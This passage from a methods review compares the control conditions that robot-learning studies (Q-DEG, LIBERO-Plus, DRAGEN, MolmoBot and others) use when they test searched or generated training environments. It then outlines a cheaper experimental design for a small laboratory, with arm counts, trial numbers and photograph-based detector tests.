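| Searched images (Agarwal and Chinchali) | Random image changes; separately generated tests | Random images from the same renderer |
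| LIBERO-Plus | Seven kinds of change scored separately | Camera views far from those in training |
| VLA-Retain | Training on one kind of change and testing on the others | Retraining of the whole model |
| Q-DEG (Zhao and colleagues) | Random data and a second search; equal search budgets and training steps; interleaved real trials | Whole kinds of change left out; a new search after retraining |
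| DRAGEN | Domain randomization tested on a real arm | Random objects from the same learned model |
| MARTENS | Photographs of the real workplace | Equally many random scenes, tested on the photographs |
| ADEPT | The same terrain generator with and without matching to skill | The same comparison outdoors |
| MolmoBot | Real rooms; a rival with the same architecture | Training sets that differ only in camera variety |
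| RoboSnap | Real-data arm; equal training steps | Another room; a kind of change left out |
| WorldUAV | Another synthetic dataset at equal size; several real test sets | Real footage retrieved for the same purpose |

Q-DEG comes closest to the full design. It also repeats each search three times to see how much the number of useful environments varies. In five of the other studies (Dreossi and colleagues, Lambertenghi and colleagues, Agarwal and Chinchali, DRAGEN, and MARTENS), the missing control is ordinary data from the same source. This control is one of the easiest to add because it needs no search and no robot.

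### A version for a small laboratory

A small laboratory should keep the control, random and targeted arms, with three training runs each. That makes nine runs, compared with 25 for the full five arms and another 30 for leaving out each of the six factors. It can split the scenes by street, leave out only one factor, and repeat the search once per arm. It can replace the second generator with 100 scenes built by a colleague who hasn't seen the results of the search. The distance plot takes almost no extra work, because the simulator has already recorded the parameters.

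For the real test, the laboratory can compare the random and targeted arms in 40 interleaved trials each. This is enough to detect a difference between 50% and 80% success, but probably not a gain of 10 points. If 80 trials are too many, the laboratory can test the robot's pedestrian detector on several hundred labelled photographs of people in dark clothing at dusk. It can run every arm's detector on the same photographs, so the comparison is paired and evaluators can't influence it. But photographs don't test whether the robot brakes in time.

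Without a second simulator, the laboratory can't tell whether a disappointing real result comes from one simulator's quirks or from errors that simulators share. With only one factor left out, it learns little about which skills carry over to new conditions. Because the control arm isn't in the street trials, the laboratory can tell whether targeted data beats random data there, but not whether either improves on the original robot.
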